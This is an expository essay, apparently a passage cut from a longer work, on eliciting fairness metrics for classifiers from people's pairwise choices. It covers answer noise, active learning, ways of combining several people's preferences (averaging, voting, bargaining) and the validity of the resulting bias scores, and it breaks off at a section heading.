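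The kidney results come from laypeople who chose between individual patients and had no stake in the result. Answers might be steadier when people compare two cancer classifiers, because that involves only two kinds of error. But the task is also less familiar, and the fairness queries include classifiers that reject everyone in a group, which could have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured the rate for either kind of query, so the kidney results are only a rough guide.

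### What wrong answers do to the search

Suppose each answer in a metric elicitation session has a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 answers in the two-class search are correct is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%.

The search can still succeed despite some wrong answers, because many of them don't affect the result. In the version that Ali and colleagues print, the fourth answer in each round has no effect, because the program keeps the upper half of the interval whatever that answer is. For the doctor with a true a₀ of 0.2, the only answer in the first round that can make the search go wrong by itself is the choice between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5. If we follow every possible sequence of answers through the five rounds, the final interval contains 0.2 in about 38% of runs. That is far better than 4%, but the program would still report a wrong interval in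 most runs.

The size of the error in the reported ratio depends on when the wrong answer is given. A wrong answer in the first round can turn a ratio of about 4 into 2.8 or less, as in the earlier example. A wrong answer in the last round changes the reported ratio from 3.9 to 4.8 at most.

Fortunately, the hardest questions tend to come late. In the decisive question of the first round, the doctor can have 156 fewer false alarms per thousand patients in exchange for 94 more missed cancers, a rate of 1.7 to 1. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm can easily reject that. In one question of the last round, the trade is 12.6 fewer false alarms for about 3 more missed cancers, which is 4.1 to 1 and almost exactly the doctor's own ratio. A binary search always ends with close questions like this one, because it looks for the point where the person is indifferent.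 Boerstler and colleagues' participants also changed their answers most often on close questions.

The method's guarantees rest on a noise model that allows wrong answers only when two classifiers are within a small, fixed margin of each other in value. This is partly realistic, but in the kidney data, changed answers become gradually less common as pairs get easier, and they still occur occasionally on easy pairs. If only 1% of first-round answers and 15% of later ones were wrong, the chance of a correct final interval would rise from 38% to 43%, and the worst errors would become rare. So the guarantees describe the typical mistake fairly well, but they don't cover the rare early mistake, which does the most harm.

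Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would lower the error rate from 15% to 6% and raise the chance of a correct interval to about 69%. But it would triple the number of questions, and it works only if the three answers are independent, which is unlikely when someone remembers their earlier answers.

The fairness version needs at least three such searches, one for the error weights and two for the gap weights. If each had the same 38% chance of success, all three would succeed in about one session in eighteen.

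### Whether there is a fixed preference to find

So far, we have assumed that the person already has a weight and that a wrong answer departs from it. In an unfamiliar setting, however, people partly construct their preferences while making choices. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) applies this finding from psychology to elicitation. A person's first few answers may therefore differ from the view they eventually reach, and they may have had no earlier preference to misreport.

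This is especially a problem for a binary search, because the first answers rule out the largest range of weights. A doctor who has never compared two confusion matrices decides which half of the range to keep while still working out what matters. Practice questions whose answers the program ignores would help, if people settle on a view quickly. Ali and colleagues began with a training phase, but it was meant to teach people to read the charts, not to help them form a view about the errors.

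One reply is that people's values may be stable even when their choices aren't. Keswani and colleagues' 2024 paper cites work on this "value-action gap", in which a person holds steadily to a principle but applies it differently from case to case. The cancer trial is an example, since its subjects were sure which error was worse but not by how much. On this view, elicitation can find which error a person thinks is worse quite reliably, but the exact ratio much less reliably. But a developer could learn which error is worse by asking one question, and the purpose of metric elicitation is to find the ratio.

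Boerstler and colleagues suggest that a person may instead be indifferent between two options with similar scores. Someone who picks one today and the other tomorrow could then still be following a stable rule. This would be reassuring for metric elicitation, because a person who is indifferent over a range of thresholds loses little whichever one the program selects. But the choice still matters to patients, because a slightly different threshold changes who receives treatment, even if the doctor regards the totals as equally good.

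The answers alone often can't show which explanation is right. Keswani and colleagues (2025) found that the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. These participants may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are the ones to use. Or they may have become tired and started answering less carefully, which would favour the earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

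### When choosing questions adaptively stops helping

Metric elicitation is a form of active learning, in which a program uses earlier answers to choose the next question. This reduces the number of questions needed if the earlier answers are a good guide. Keswani and colleagues studied what happens when they aren't. They simulated people who compared up to 50 pairs of options described by 3 to 15 features, and tested two kinds of active learning against a program that asked about random pairs.

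In one set of simulations, the person's weights changed partway through. With five features, the better of the two active methods usually overtook random questions again within about 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, neither active method did better than random questions, and they sometimes did worse. Questions chosen to refine the old weights can be poor for finding new ones.

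Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the program assumed the wrong kind of preference, and it lost more as the mismatch grew. The program fitted a weighted sum, while some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, gave a feature more weight when another was present, or used information that the program didn't have. The same kind of mismatch arises when a person objects to unequal selection rates, because the 2020 fairness metric cannot express that objection.

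The effect of noise depended on its source. If the person had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged close calls, the better active method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage over random questions. For example, a doctor might think of a relative on one question and a crowded clinic on the next, so their ratio moves between 6 and 2. This doctor has no single true ratio for majority voting to recover.

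The active methods in these simulations keep all earlier answers and refit the model each time. The binary search permanently drops half of its range each round, so it would probably do worse if the person answering changed their mind. Zilberstein and colleagues found something similar in their simulations. Running a binary search on one attribute at a time needed very few questions when answers were perfect, but it lost the most accuracy when answers were noisy. Their own method had about 30% less error. It starts with questions that each cut through the middle of the remaining set of possible weights, then eliminates candidates that can no longer be the best.

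### Checks a practitioner can run

The simplest check is to repeat some questions, ideally on another day, with the two classifiers' positions on the screen swapped. Swapping them also exposes people who tend to pick the option on the left. Some of the repeated questions should be close calls, because easy ones will nearly always get the same answer. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate. If two of the ten answers change, the person's true rate of change could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. Pooling repeats from several people gives a better estimate of how reliable the questions are, but not of how reliable any one person is.

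A practitioner should also hold back some comparisons to test the finished metric against simple alternatives. Ali and colleagues suggest asking people for their best guess at the cost ratio as a baseline. Equal weights and "fewer missed cancers" could also serve as baselines. The held-back questions should be ones on which the elicited metric and the baseline disagree, because random pairs make a weak test, as the 96% agreement showed. If people give their usual answer to such questions 86% of the time, no fixed metric can predict more than 86% of their answers on average.

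Zilberstein and colleagues also compared the weighted sum with predictions from three language models. The models were given the earlier answers and written explanations of the 13 participants who explained their choices, and some were also given the fitted weights. They predicted 65% to 79% of the test answers correctly, while the weighted sum alone predicted 82%. This is some evidence that a linear metric was adequate for those six outcomes, although a test with 130 answers can't rule out a somewhat better alternative.

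If the repeats show that people do change their answers, the program should treat each answer as evidence and not as proof. A common choice is the logit model, which Yokota and Nakao used:

P(h₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·[φ(h₁) − φ(h₂)]))

The number k measures how consistent the person is. At k = 0 they answer at random, and as k grows they approach the perfect oracle. In between, mistakes are common on close comparisons and rare on easy ones, which matches the kidney data better than a sharp cutoff does.

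Even a cruder model with a fixed 15% error rate prevents the worst failures. In the worked example, a doctor prefers a threshold of 0.25 to one of 0.5 if a₀ is below 0.375. Suppose every value of a₀ is equally likely at first and the doctor picks 0.5 by mistake. The binary search would permanently rule out a₀ = 0.2. A program that uses Bayes' rule would instead give the range below 0.375 a probability of about 10%, and two further answers pointing to that range would raise it to 77%. However, correct answers also count for less, so the program needs more of them to reach the same precision.

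Such a program assigns a probability to every possible weight, so it can report an interval. In the two-group example, the original classifier is better than the stricter one for anyone who thinks a false negative is more than 3.25 times as bad as a false positive. An interval from 3.6 to 4.3 therefore favours the original classifier. An interval from 2.5 to 5 also has a midpoint near 4, but it includes 3.25, so it doesn't settle the choice. The developer can then ask more questions or tell the person that their answers don't favour either classifier.

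The interface can also let people say that they see no difference. Zilberstein and colleagues offered a "too close to call" button, which participants used for 12 of the 260 test questions. Without it, these people would have to guess, and the program would treat the guess as a preference. Lopes de Souza and colleagues recommend showing individual cases instead of error rates, because people who aren't experts in classification may find proportions hard to compare. Their program picks a few real examples on which two classifiers differ, choosing them so that the person's preference between the classifiers halves the range of possible values. In simulations it never needed more than 12 examples per question. But a set that small could mislead people about rare errors, and representing a gap between groups with it would be even harder.

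Asking fewer questions reduces fatigue, and a developer who only wants to choose among existing classifiers may not need precise weights. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) proposes a method for this situation. It uses the ratio judgments of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which the person says how many times better one option is than another. After each answer, the program re-ranks the options and asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option they haven't yet compared it with. It stops when the chance that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best option is at most 10%.

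In simulations, the program could ask for at most two further comparisons per option after a short initial set, and the stopping rule left 11% to 36% of these unused. When the program stopped early, its choice was more than 5% worse than the best option in at most 9.5% of runs, close to the intended limit. The calculation depends on a reasonable estimate of how noisy the answers are, which a developer would have to get by repeating questions. The method asks about each pair only once, so it cannot detect whether a person would answer differently the next day.

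## Whose preferences to elicit and how to combine them

Even if each person answers consistently, a developer still has to decide whose answers to collect. In their 2020 fairness paper, Hiranandani and colleagues allow the oracle to be a single expert, a panel or everyone who uses the system. In each case, they assume that a single fixed metric produces every answer. This is a reasonable simplification for a single expert, such as a doctor, but the members of a group may each have a different metric, and the paper has no step for combining them.

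### Decision-makers, experts and the people affected

One reason to ask the accountable decision-maker is that this person has to answer for the results. If a bank's head of lending sets the weights, the board or a regulator knows whom to question. Decision-makers may also see problems that others miss. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) designed an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with organisations that hand it out. They included the charity's staff because the staff see the whole process of collecting, handling and delivering food.

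Domain experts know what errors lead to. An oncologist, unlike most patients, has seen what happens when a tumour goes untreated. That knowledge helps experts set the error weights but helps much less with the gap weights, because someone can know how harmful a missed cancer is without knowing how much worse it is when the missed cancers fall mostly on one group. Preferences also differ by profession. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) cites research on lending in which data scientists preferred group fairness while domain experts focused mainly on individual fairness. A developer who elicits preferences from only one of these professions may therefore settle the type of metric before asking any questions.

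People who favour asking those affected give practical and political reasons. Lee and colleagues argue that people often know the most about their own needs, and that taking part gives them good reason to accept the result. They cite an algorithm for setting school start times in Boston. Its developers tried to reduce racial disparities, but residents objected that it ignored other things they cared about, and the city never adopted it. Young, in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, says that such input directs technology at problems people have identified on the ground rather than ones imposed from the top down. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes a more ambitious aim, which is for marginalized communities to use participation to challenge unequal power.

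Someone still has to decide who counts as affected, and that decision can leave out the people with the most at stake. Lee and colleagues recruited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff, but not the people who eat the food. They explained that these people rarely know how the food reaches them, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organisations could speak for them. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers.

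How democratic it is to ask a whole user population depends on how the developer asks. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest A/B tests, in which the classifier that people use more wins. Suppose a new classifier raises use by 1% among 95% of users and lowers it by 15% among the other 5%. Total use rises by 0.2%, so the new classifier wins. Applicants whom a lender has already turned away may not be users, so the test could leave them out.

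### What affected people ask for

Letting people build their own criteria shows how much a fixed formula leaves out. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, worked with 18 people who had no AI training, on a model that rates credit. Participants described fairness in their own words, then used a prototype tool to turn their ideas into measurable criteria, with a researcher's help. Sessions took about 95 minutes, and people produced 47 criteria:

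| Type of criterion | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing outcome metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

Ψ can't represent any of the 18 rules about features, such as a ban on using gender, because two models with identical error rates can use different features. It also can't represent the eight combinations, which all required every part to hold at once, because under Ψ a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. But three of the six new metrics were the false negative rate, which Ψ already includes.

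Participants also chose different groups to protect. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 concerned features that the researchers did not class as legally protected. One person wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else. A developer who fixes the groups in advance would miss preferences like this one.

The researchers recruited a small sample through a university. They explained eight standard metrics before participants built their criteria, which may have shaped the results, although they told participants to treat the metrics only as examples.

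### When the oracle is the party being judged

An auditor who elicits the metric from the company under audit may excuse the company's bias. Of the earlier classifiers X and Y, X makes fewer errors, but its gaps between groups are 10 points, compared with 2 points for Y. A lender with the error and gap weights from that example and a λ of 0.1 prefers X and deploys it. An auditor who applies the lender's metric will find that X is the better classifier. If the lender's λ is low because the lender cares little about the group that X treats worse, the auditor is judging X by a metric that reflects that indifference.

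The lender can also answer strategically. It knows which classifier it has deployed, so it can choose whatever answers make that classifier look best.

An audit of this kind can still catch a company that breaks its own standard. If the lender's answers imply a λ of 0.5, then Y is better by the lender's own metric, and the lender has to explain why it uses X. Eliciting the metric before anyone builds the classifier makes it harder for the lender to answer strategically, because it doesn't yet know which answers will help it.

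Taking the metric from someone else reduces the circularity but may introduce that person's own interests. Loan applicants might give too little weight to defaults, and experts who trained inside an institution may share its habits. Luo and colleagues' 2026 study gives some reason to think that affected people aren't simply self-serving. Thirteen of the 18 participants tried to imagine the biases other people might face, while five reasoned from their own disadvantages. But no participant received a credit decision, so the study can't show how people would answer after being refused credit.

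### What people prefer and what is just

If a metric reflects the preferences of a whole population, the majority largely decides how much protection a minority gets. In the two-group example, the stricter classifier makes fewer errors but leaves group B's true positive rate 20 points below group A's. With equal weights on the two errors and on the two gaps, anyone with a λ above about 0.11 prefers the original classifier.

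Suppose group B makes up 10% of the people a developer asks. Its members have a λ of 0.5, and everyone else has a λ of 0.05. The average is 0.095, so the averaged metric ranks the stricter classifier higher. If group B made up 20%, the average would be 0.14 and the original classifier would rank higher. The protection that qualified people in group B get therefore depends on the group's share of the people asked, even though each of them faces the same risk of rejection in both cases.

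*Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) proposes to count some unequal treatment as fair if it matches what the individuals themselves want. It acknowledges related problems: the available outcomes may already suit the majority, a society's idea of fairness may require going against individual preferences, and a program may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar criticism by Rogowski and John, who argue that common ways of combining preferences about healthcare may not produce equitable results.

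Supporters of elicitation can rightly reply that any metric involves someone's judgment. A developer who gives every error and gap equal weight and sets λ to 0.5 has also made a judgment, without asking anyone. This is a good argument against treating default metrics as neutral, but it doesn't show that a majority's judgment is the right one to use when a minority bears the harm.

One compromise is to set a minimum level of protection first and elicit preferences only among classifiers that meet it. A limit of 5 points on the gap in true positive rates would rule out the stricter classifier whatever the value of λ. Someone has to choose the limit, and the law may restrict the choice, but the limit wouldn't loosen just because the protected group is small.

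The wording of the question also matters. "Which classifier would you rather have?" invites people to consider their own chances, while "Which classifier treats people more fairly?" asks them to judge how it treats everyone. Metric elicitation works the same way with either question, so a developer should report which one people answered.

### A group may have no metric

Even a group of perfectly consistent people may have no metric for a program to find. Consider three classifiers:

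| Classifier | False negative rate | False positive rate | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30 points |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| C | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

Three people vote, and each cares about only one column. The first cares about false negatives and ranks the options A, C, B. The second cares about false positives and ranks them B, A, C. The third cares about the gap and ranks them C, B, A. A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, each by two votes to one.

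A metric would have to score A above C, C above B, and B above A, which is impossible. Asking more questions doesn't help, because nobody has made a mistake. If the group votes on two classifiers and then compares the winner with the third, whoever orders the questions can choose the final result. B wins if the first vote is between A and C, A wins if it is between C and B, and C wins if it is between B and A.

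This can't happen if people disagree only about where to set one threshold and each person's preference has a single peak. Suppose three doctors want cancer thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The first two would vote for 0.2 over any higher threshold, since a higher one would be further from both their peaks, and the last two would vote for 0.2 over any lower one. The median doctor's choice therefore beats every alternative.

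A cycle among three options also requires each option to be somebody's last choice, as A, B and C all are in the table. With single peaks, nobody ranks the middle of three thresholds last, because moving to it from one of the ends always brings a person closer to their peak. A panel of doctors can therefore serve as the oracle in the two-class search by voting on each query. For linear metrics, the panel answers exactly as its median member would, so the search finds the median a₀.

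The same argument works for λ if everyone already agrees on the error weights and gap weights, because the difference in cost between two classifiers changes sign at most once as λ increases. A group could settle the other weights first and vote only on λ. If its members disagree about several weights at once, as the three voters do, a cycle is possible.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging always produces a metric, but it may not be one that most people support. Suppose three people use the same weights to compare X and Y but have λs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Anyone with a λ below one third prefers X, so X wins a vote by two to one. But their average λ is 0.4, which favours Y.

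Comparisons reveal only the proportions of a person's weights, not whether 0.01 on one person's metric matters as much as 0.01 on another's. By their own metrics, the third person would lose 0.078 from having X instead of Y, while the other two would lose 0.039 and 0.006 from having Y instead of X. These figures aren't enough to defend Y on the grounds that the third person feels much more strongly.

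The result also depends on which quantity the developer averages. If one doctor thinks a missed cancer is as bad as one false alarm and another thinks it is as bad as nine, the average of the two ratios is 5. Their values of a₀ are 0.5 and 0.1, and the average of those, 0.3, corresponds to a ratio of 2.3.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to minorities. They studied the method in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which drew on 1.3 million people's choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each person has a list of weights on features of the outcome, and the car follows the average list. In Feffer and colleagues' model, everyone in the majority has one list and everyone in the minority has another. The angle between the lists measures how far the two groups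 disagree. For a minority of 30%, the model gives these results:

| Angle between the lists | Choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when the disagreement is greatest.

The bottom three rows can't arise with Ψ. Its weights can't be negative, so two people's lists of weights are never more than 90 degrees apart. Averaging therefore looks fairly harmless for fairness metrics under the model, which assumes that every kind of trade-off is equally common. However, if real classifiers mostly offer one point less error for one point more gap, a 70% majority that cares only about errors will win every time.

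Strategic answers make this worse for the minority. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always misreport its weights so that the average equals its true weights. Against a 30% minority, it never has to shift its reported weights by more than about 25 degrees. Its members don't need to coordinate, as long as they know roughly where the average lies and how large the groups are. In any equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their answers, the majority wins every dispute. To manipulate metric elicitation, a person would have to fake many answers consistently, but someone who wants to lower the average λ can do so by always picking the classifier with fewer errors.

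Taking the median of each weight gives no individual a reason to lie, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and using their weights also gives nobody a reason to lie, and it gives the minority a 30% chance of deciding. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have found random selection unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else.

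A program that treats a group as a single oracle, pooling everybody's answers and fitting one set of weights, has a similar bias. In a small experiment on the self-driving car data, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found signs that a model trained on the combined answers leans towards majority opinion.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging angles instead. Its "angular mean" is the list of weights with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's lists. With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's list to the minority's, so the minority wins 30% of disputes. Baharav and colleagues prove that, with any number of groups, each group agrees in the long run with a share of the resulting pairwise rankings at least as large as its share of the population. The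 proof makes the same assumption about trade-offs as Feffer and colleagues' model.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts choices on which everyone agrees. If the angle between the two groups' preferences is 90 degrees, they agree on half of all choices, so a 30% minority gets its guaranteed share even if it loses every disagreement.

Baharav and colleagues also compared five rules on real people's weights for decisions about self-driving cars, kidney patients and food donations. The rules gave nearly identical results because people's weights were fairly similar. The results diverged when the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, ordinary averaging then left at least one person with 30% of their proportional share, whereas the angular mean gave everyone at least 3.3 times theirs. A developer should therefore check how much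 people's weights differ before putting much effort into choosing a rule.

### Voting on classifiers

*WeBuildAI* combines people's preferences by using their models to vote rather than by averaging the models' weights. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients for a donation, and a program fitted weights to the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and they chose whichever model represented them better. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, a recipient gets no points for last place on a list, one for second-to-last, and so on, and the recipient with the most total points comes first.

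Before the project, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. In tests on past data, the new algorithm distributed food more equitably than the charity's dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Of the initial 23 participants, 15 completed all the individual sessions, which were spread over a year. These results are good evidence that a small, committed group can build such a system, but the charity's stakeholders had much more in common than a lender and the applicants it rejects.

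Each person's fairness metric could likewise be used to rank the classifiers. A Borda vote needs only these rankings, so it avoids comparing one person's units with another's. But the result depends on which classifiers are on the list. In the three-way cycle, A, B and C get 3 points each. Adding a slightly worse copy of A, with rates of 11% and 21% and a gap of 31 points, changes the totals to 6 for A, 5 for B, 4 for C and 3 for the copy. A company that favours A could therefore make it win by adding a classifier that nobody would choose.

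### Bargaining

Bargaining starts from the outcome people would get if they failed to agree. In John Nash's version, the group picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over that outcome. Rescaling one person's metric doesn't change which option wins, so the metrics don't need a common unit.

Suppose the fallback is the current classifier, which has error rates of 30% and a gap of 30 points. A, B and C each leave one of the three voters no better off, so the product of the voters' gains is zero for all three. A developer could pick A, B or C at random for each case. That mixture has error rates of 20% and a gap of at most 20 points, so every voter gains at least 10 points and the product is at least 1,000. The bargainers would choose the mixture, although two applicants with identical records could get different decisions.

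The weakness of bargaining is that its outcome depends on what happens if talks fail. If a lender would keep its current classifier, and that classifier already suits it, the lender has little reason to concede anything.

People can also negotiate a metric through discussion. In *EARN Fairness*, 18 people without AI knowledge each named their three favourite metrics, the limits they would accept and their reasons. They then met in teams to choose or define one metric together. Discussion lets people explain a choice or change their minds, which no formula for combining weights allows. Feffer and colleagues recommend debate alongside voting. However, all 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* were potential loan applicants, so the study didn't test whether applicants can reach a fair agreement with a lender.

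### Keeping the metrics separate

Instead of combining the metrics, a developer can report how each classifier does under each person's metric. For X and Y, the developer would report that X is better for anyone with a λ below one third, which includes two of the three people. For A, B and C, the developer would report that each is one person's first choice and another's last. The developer can still rule out a classifier if every person's metric ranks it below the same alternative.

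Someone then has to make the choice openly and answer for it. *WeBuildAI* partly meets this requirement. Its algorithm only makes recommendations, and it shows the charity's staff each option's Borda score alongside its average rank within each stakeholder group. A similar display could show a lender's staff that a classifier scores well overall but has the worst average rank among applicants.

Reporting each person's preferences separately can exaggerate disagreement if people change their answers as often as they did in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, so a developer should repeat questions before concluding that two people's values differ. But separate reports can include criteria that an average can't, such as the rule that a credit model must not use gender.

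## What an elicited metric says about an algorithm's bias

A bias score built on an elicited metric depends on the classifier, the data an auditor tests it on, and the weights elicited from the person who answered the questions. A different person's weights give a different score, even if the classifier and the data stay the same. The score therefore measures how bad one person would consider the classifier's results on those data, not a property of the algorithm alone.

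Auditors can't compare scores between people, either. Classifier X, with its 10-point gaps, gets a penalty of 0.196 from the oracle with a λ of 0.3. Someone with the same error and gap weights but a λ of 0.8 cares far more about gaps, yet gives X a penalty of only 0.156. X's penalty for gaps (0.140) is smaller than its penalty for errors (0.220), so the higher λ lowers the total by moving weight from errors to gaps. The second person still thinks X is the worse classifier, because Y's penalty on their metric is only 0.078.

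A low score also doesn't mean small gaps, because Ψ adds errors and gaps together. An auditor who wants to discuss bias in the narrower sense should report the two parts separately. Y has a smaller gap than X in both error rates regardless of the weights, but which classifier is better overall depends on them.

### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply ideas from the social sciences to scores of this kind. A construct is something researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, so they infer it from things they can observe, such as students' test results. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result, and valid if it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests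 that the score was measuring something other than teaching.

An elicited metric might measure a person's preferences well but an algorithm's unfairness badly. For example, a lender's λ of 0.05 may describe the lender's preferences perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether the lender treats applicants fairly.

Repeating the elicitation on another day tests its reliability. But Jacobs and Wallach point out that a different result is evidence of unreliability only if the person's preference, the construct being measured, hasn't changed.

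The test data add a second source of random error. Suppose each group contains 500 truly negative people and the false positive rate is about 14%. The measured gap then has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so Y's true gap could easily be 0 or 6 points instead of 2. Taking absolute values also makes small gaps look bigger. If two groups had identical true rates, the measured gap would still average about 1.8 points with 500 truly negative people in each group, or 5.5 points with 50, so a classifier can look unfair to a small group purely by chance.

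Validity is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds. The simplest, face validity, means only that the results look plausible. The table shows how the other six apply to an elicited metric.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The formula covers what the person means by fairness and combines it correctly | Ask the person to describe unfair treatment before the first query |
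| Convergent | The weights agree with other sound measures of the same preference | Ask for stated weights as well |
| Discriminant | The weights don't reflect something else, such as skill at reading charts | Change the chart and see whether λ moves |
| Predictive | The metric predicts related things that nobody used to build it | See whether the person later objects to decisions by the top-ranked classifier |
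| Hypothesis | The results support well-founded expectations | Check that people who campaign for equal treatment have a higher λ |
| Consequential | Using the metric has acceptable effects | Follow what happens to each group after deployment |

Jacobs and Wallach treat agreement with held-out answers, such as the 91% in the cancer trial, as distinct from predictive validity, though the two look similar. The held-out questions have the same format and show the same kinds of rate as the questions used to fit the weights, so agreement shows that the formula summarises how the person answers such questions. This is evidence for one part of content validity, that a weighted sum describes how the person combines the rates on the screen. Agreement can't reveal a missing criterion, such as equal selection rates, that neither set of questions covers.

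Convergent validity is also difficult to test, because nobody has yet validated another measure of these preferences. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between unproven measures can give false security. They expect COMPAS scores to correlate with other risk scores that also treat arrests as crimes, but this would be weak evidence that either predicts crime. Similarly, two elicitation methods that show people only error rates could return the same λ and both miss concerns that error rates don't capture.

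More fundamentally, people disagree about what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that ProPublica and Northpointe were disagreeing about values, and that the mathematical form of the argument hid this from the people most affected. A developer who uses Ψ has already adopted ProPublica's idea that fairness concerns error rates, and should say so. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) find in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that designers of fairness tests for generative AI often don't spell out what they mean by unfairness.

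### Choosing between X and Y when λ is uncertain

With the oracle's error and gap weights, the cost of X minus the cost of Y is

0.112λ − 0.056(1 − λ) = 0.168λ − 0.056

The first term comes from X's larger gaps and the second from its fewer errors. The difference is zero when λ is one third. X is better below that value, and Y is better above it.

Suppose an elicitation returns a λ of 0.30, plus or minus 0.05. X is better at the midpoint, but the interval includes one third, so the answers don't show which of the two is better. They can still rule out other classifiers. Consider a third classifier, Z, with a false positive rate of 14%, a false negative rate of 22% and a gap of 9 points in each.

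| | Cost at λ = 0.25 | Cost at λ = 0.30 | Cost at λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.192 |
| Y | 0.214 | 0.202 | 0.189 |
| Z | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.213 |

Z is worse than both X and Y across the whole interval. Checking the two ends is enough to show this, because the difference between two classifiers' values on the metric is linear in λ. The conclusion depends on the person's answers, because Z has smaller gaps than X and fewer false negatives than Y. The auditor can report that the answers rule out Z but don't settle whether X or Y is better.

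The error and gap weights are uncertain too. X has 4 points less of each error than Y and 8 points more of each gap. On the 2020 paper's scale, the two error weights add up to between 1 and 1.41, and so do the two gap weights, so the λ at which X and Y score the same must lie between 0.26 and 0.41. An auditor who knew that a person's λ was below 0.26 could recommend X without knowing any of the other weights.

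### Reporting every set of weights that fits the answers

The same reasoning works for all the weights at once. Let w be the list (1 − λ)a₁, (1 − λ)a₂, λb₁, λb₂, rescaled to add up to 1, and let m(h) list a classifier's two error rates and two gaps. The cost of h is then w·m(h), up to a constant factor. If a person prefers h₁ to h₂, their weights must satisfy

w·[m(h₂) − m(h₁)] > 0

Each answer adds one such inequality, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a set W. To compare X and Y, a standard linear program finds the smallest and largest values of w·[m(Y) − m(X)] over W. If both are positive, X is better for every set of weights that fits the answers. If both are negative, Y is better. If they have opposite signs, the answers don't determine which is better.

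In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) test this rule on evaluations of language models, in which people or programs compare two replies on several criteria. They call it "silent value completion" when a judge picks a winner without declaring the trade-off that the choice requires. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged replies that each had some advantage, and its instructions gave no trade-off. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state what it had assumed. An auditor who says X is fairer than Y without giving a λ makes the same mistake.

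In one test, Pan and colleagues used 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated two replies on four criteria and named an overall winner. They began with the strictest rule, which decides a comparison only if one reply is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. It decided 78% of the comparisons and contradicted 0.9% of the people who had named a winner. They then required each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. This decided another 756 comparisons, with 3.9% disagreement.

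Another test is closer to metric elicitation because its weights came from people's own choices. Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier comparisons from each of 80 raters and kept every set of weights that fitted those choices. For two raters, no set of weights fitted. For the rest, the weights determined the answer to 110 further comparisons, and that answer was wrong in 16 (15%) of the 106 where the rater had a clear preference. The strictest rule was wrong on 0.7%.

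So even a verdict that holds for every compatible weight can be wrong about the person. Four answers are very few, and some of the errors may reflect raters who would have answered differently on another day. But using up to eight comparisons per rater didn't help. There were 16 errors in 95, and no weights fitted the answers of four raters. The compatible set is a clear improvement on a single estimate because it shows when the answers are not enough to determine the verdict. An auditor should still test verdicts that depend on elicited weights separately from those that would hold for anyone, since a good overall figure can hide a high error rate among the verdicts that depend on the weights.

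If people answer inconsistently, the set may be empty. An auditor can then use a model that allows for wrong answers and apply the same rule to a set of weights with, say, 95% of the probability.

Pan and colleagues also replaced each rater's own scores for the replies with the average of other raters' scores. The same decision rule then disagreed with the rater's overall choice 28.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. Error rates are less personal than opinions about whether a reply is helpful, but someone who disputes the labels or the groups will also dispute the error rates, and better weights won't settle that disagreement.

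### What elicitation cannot repair

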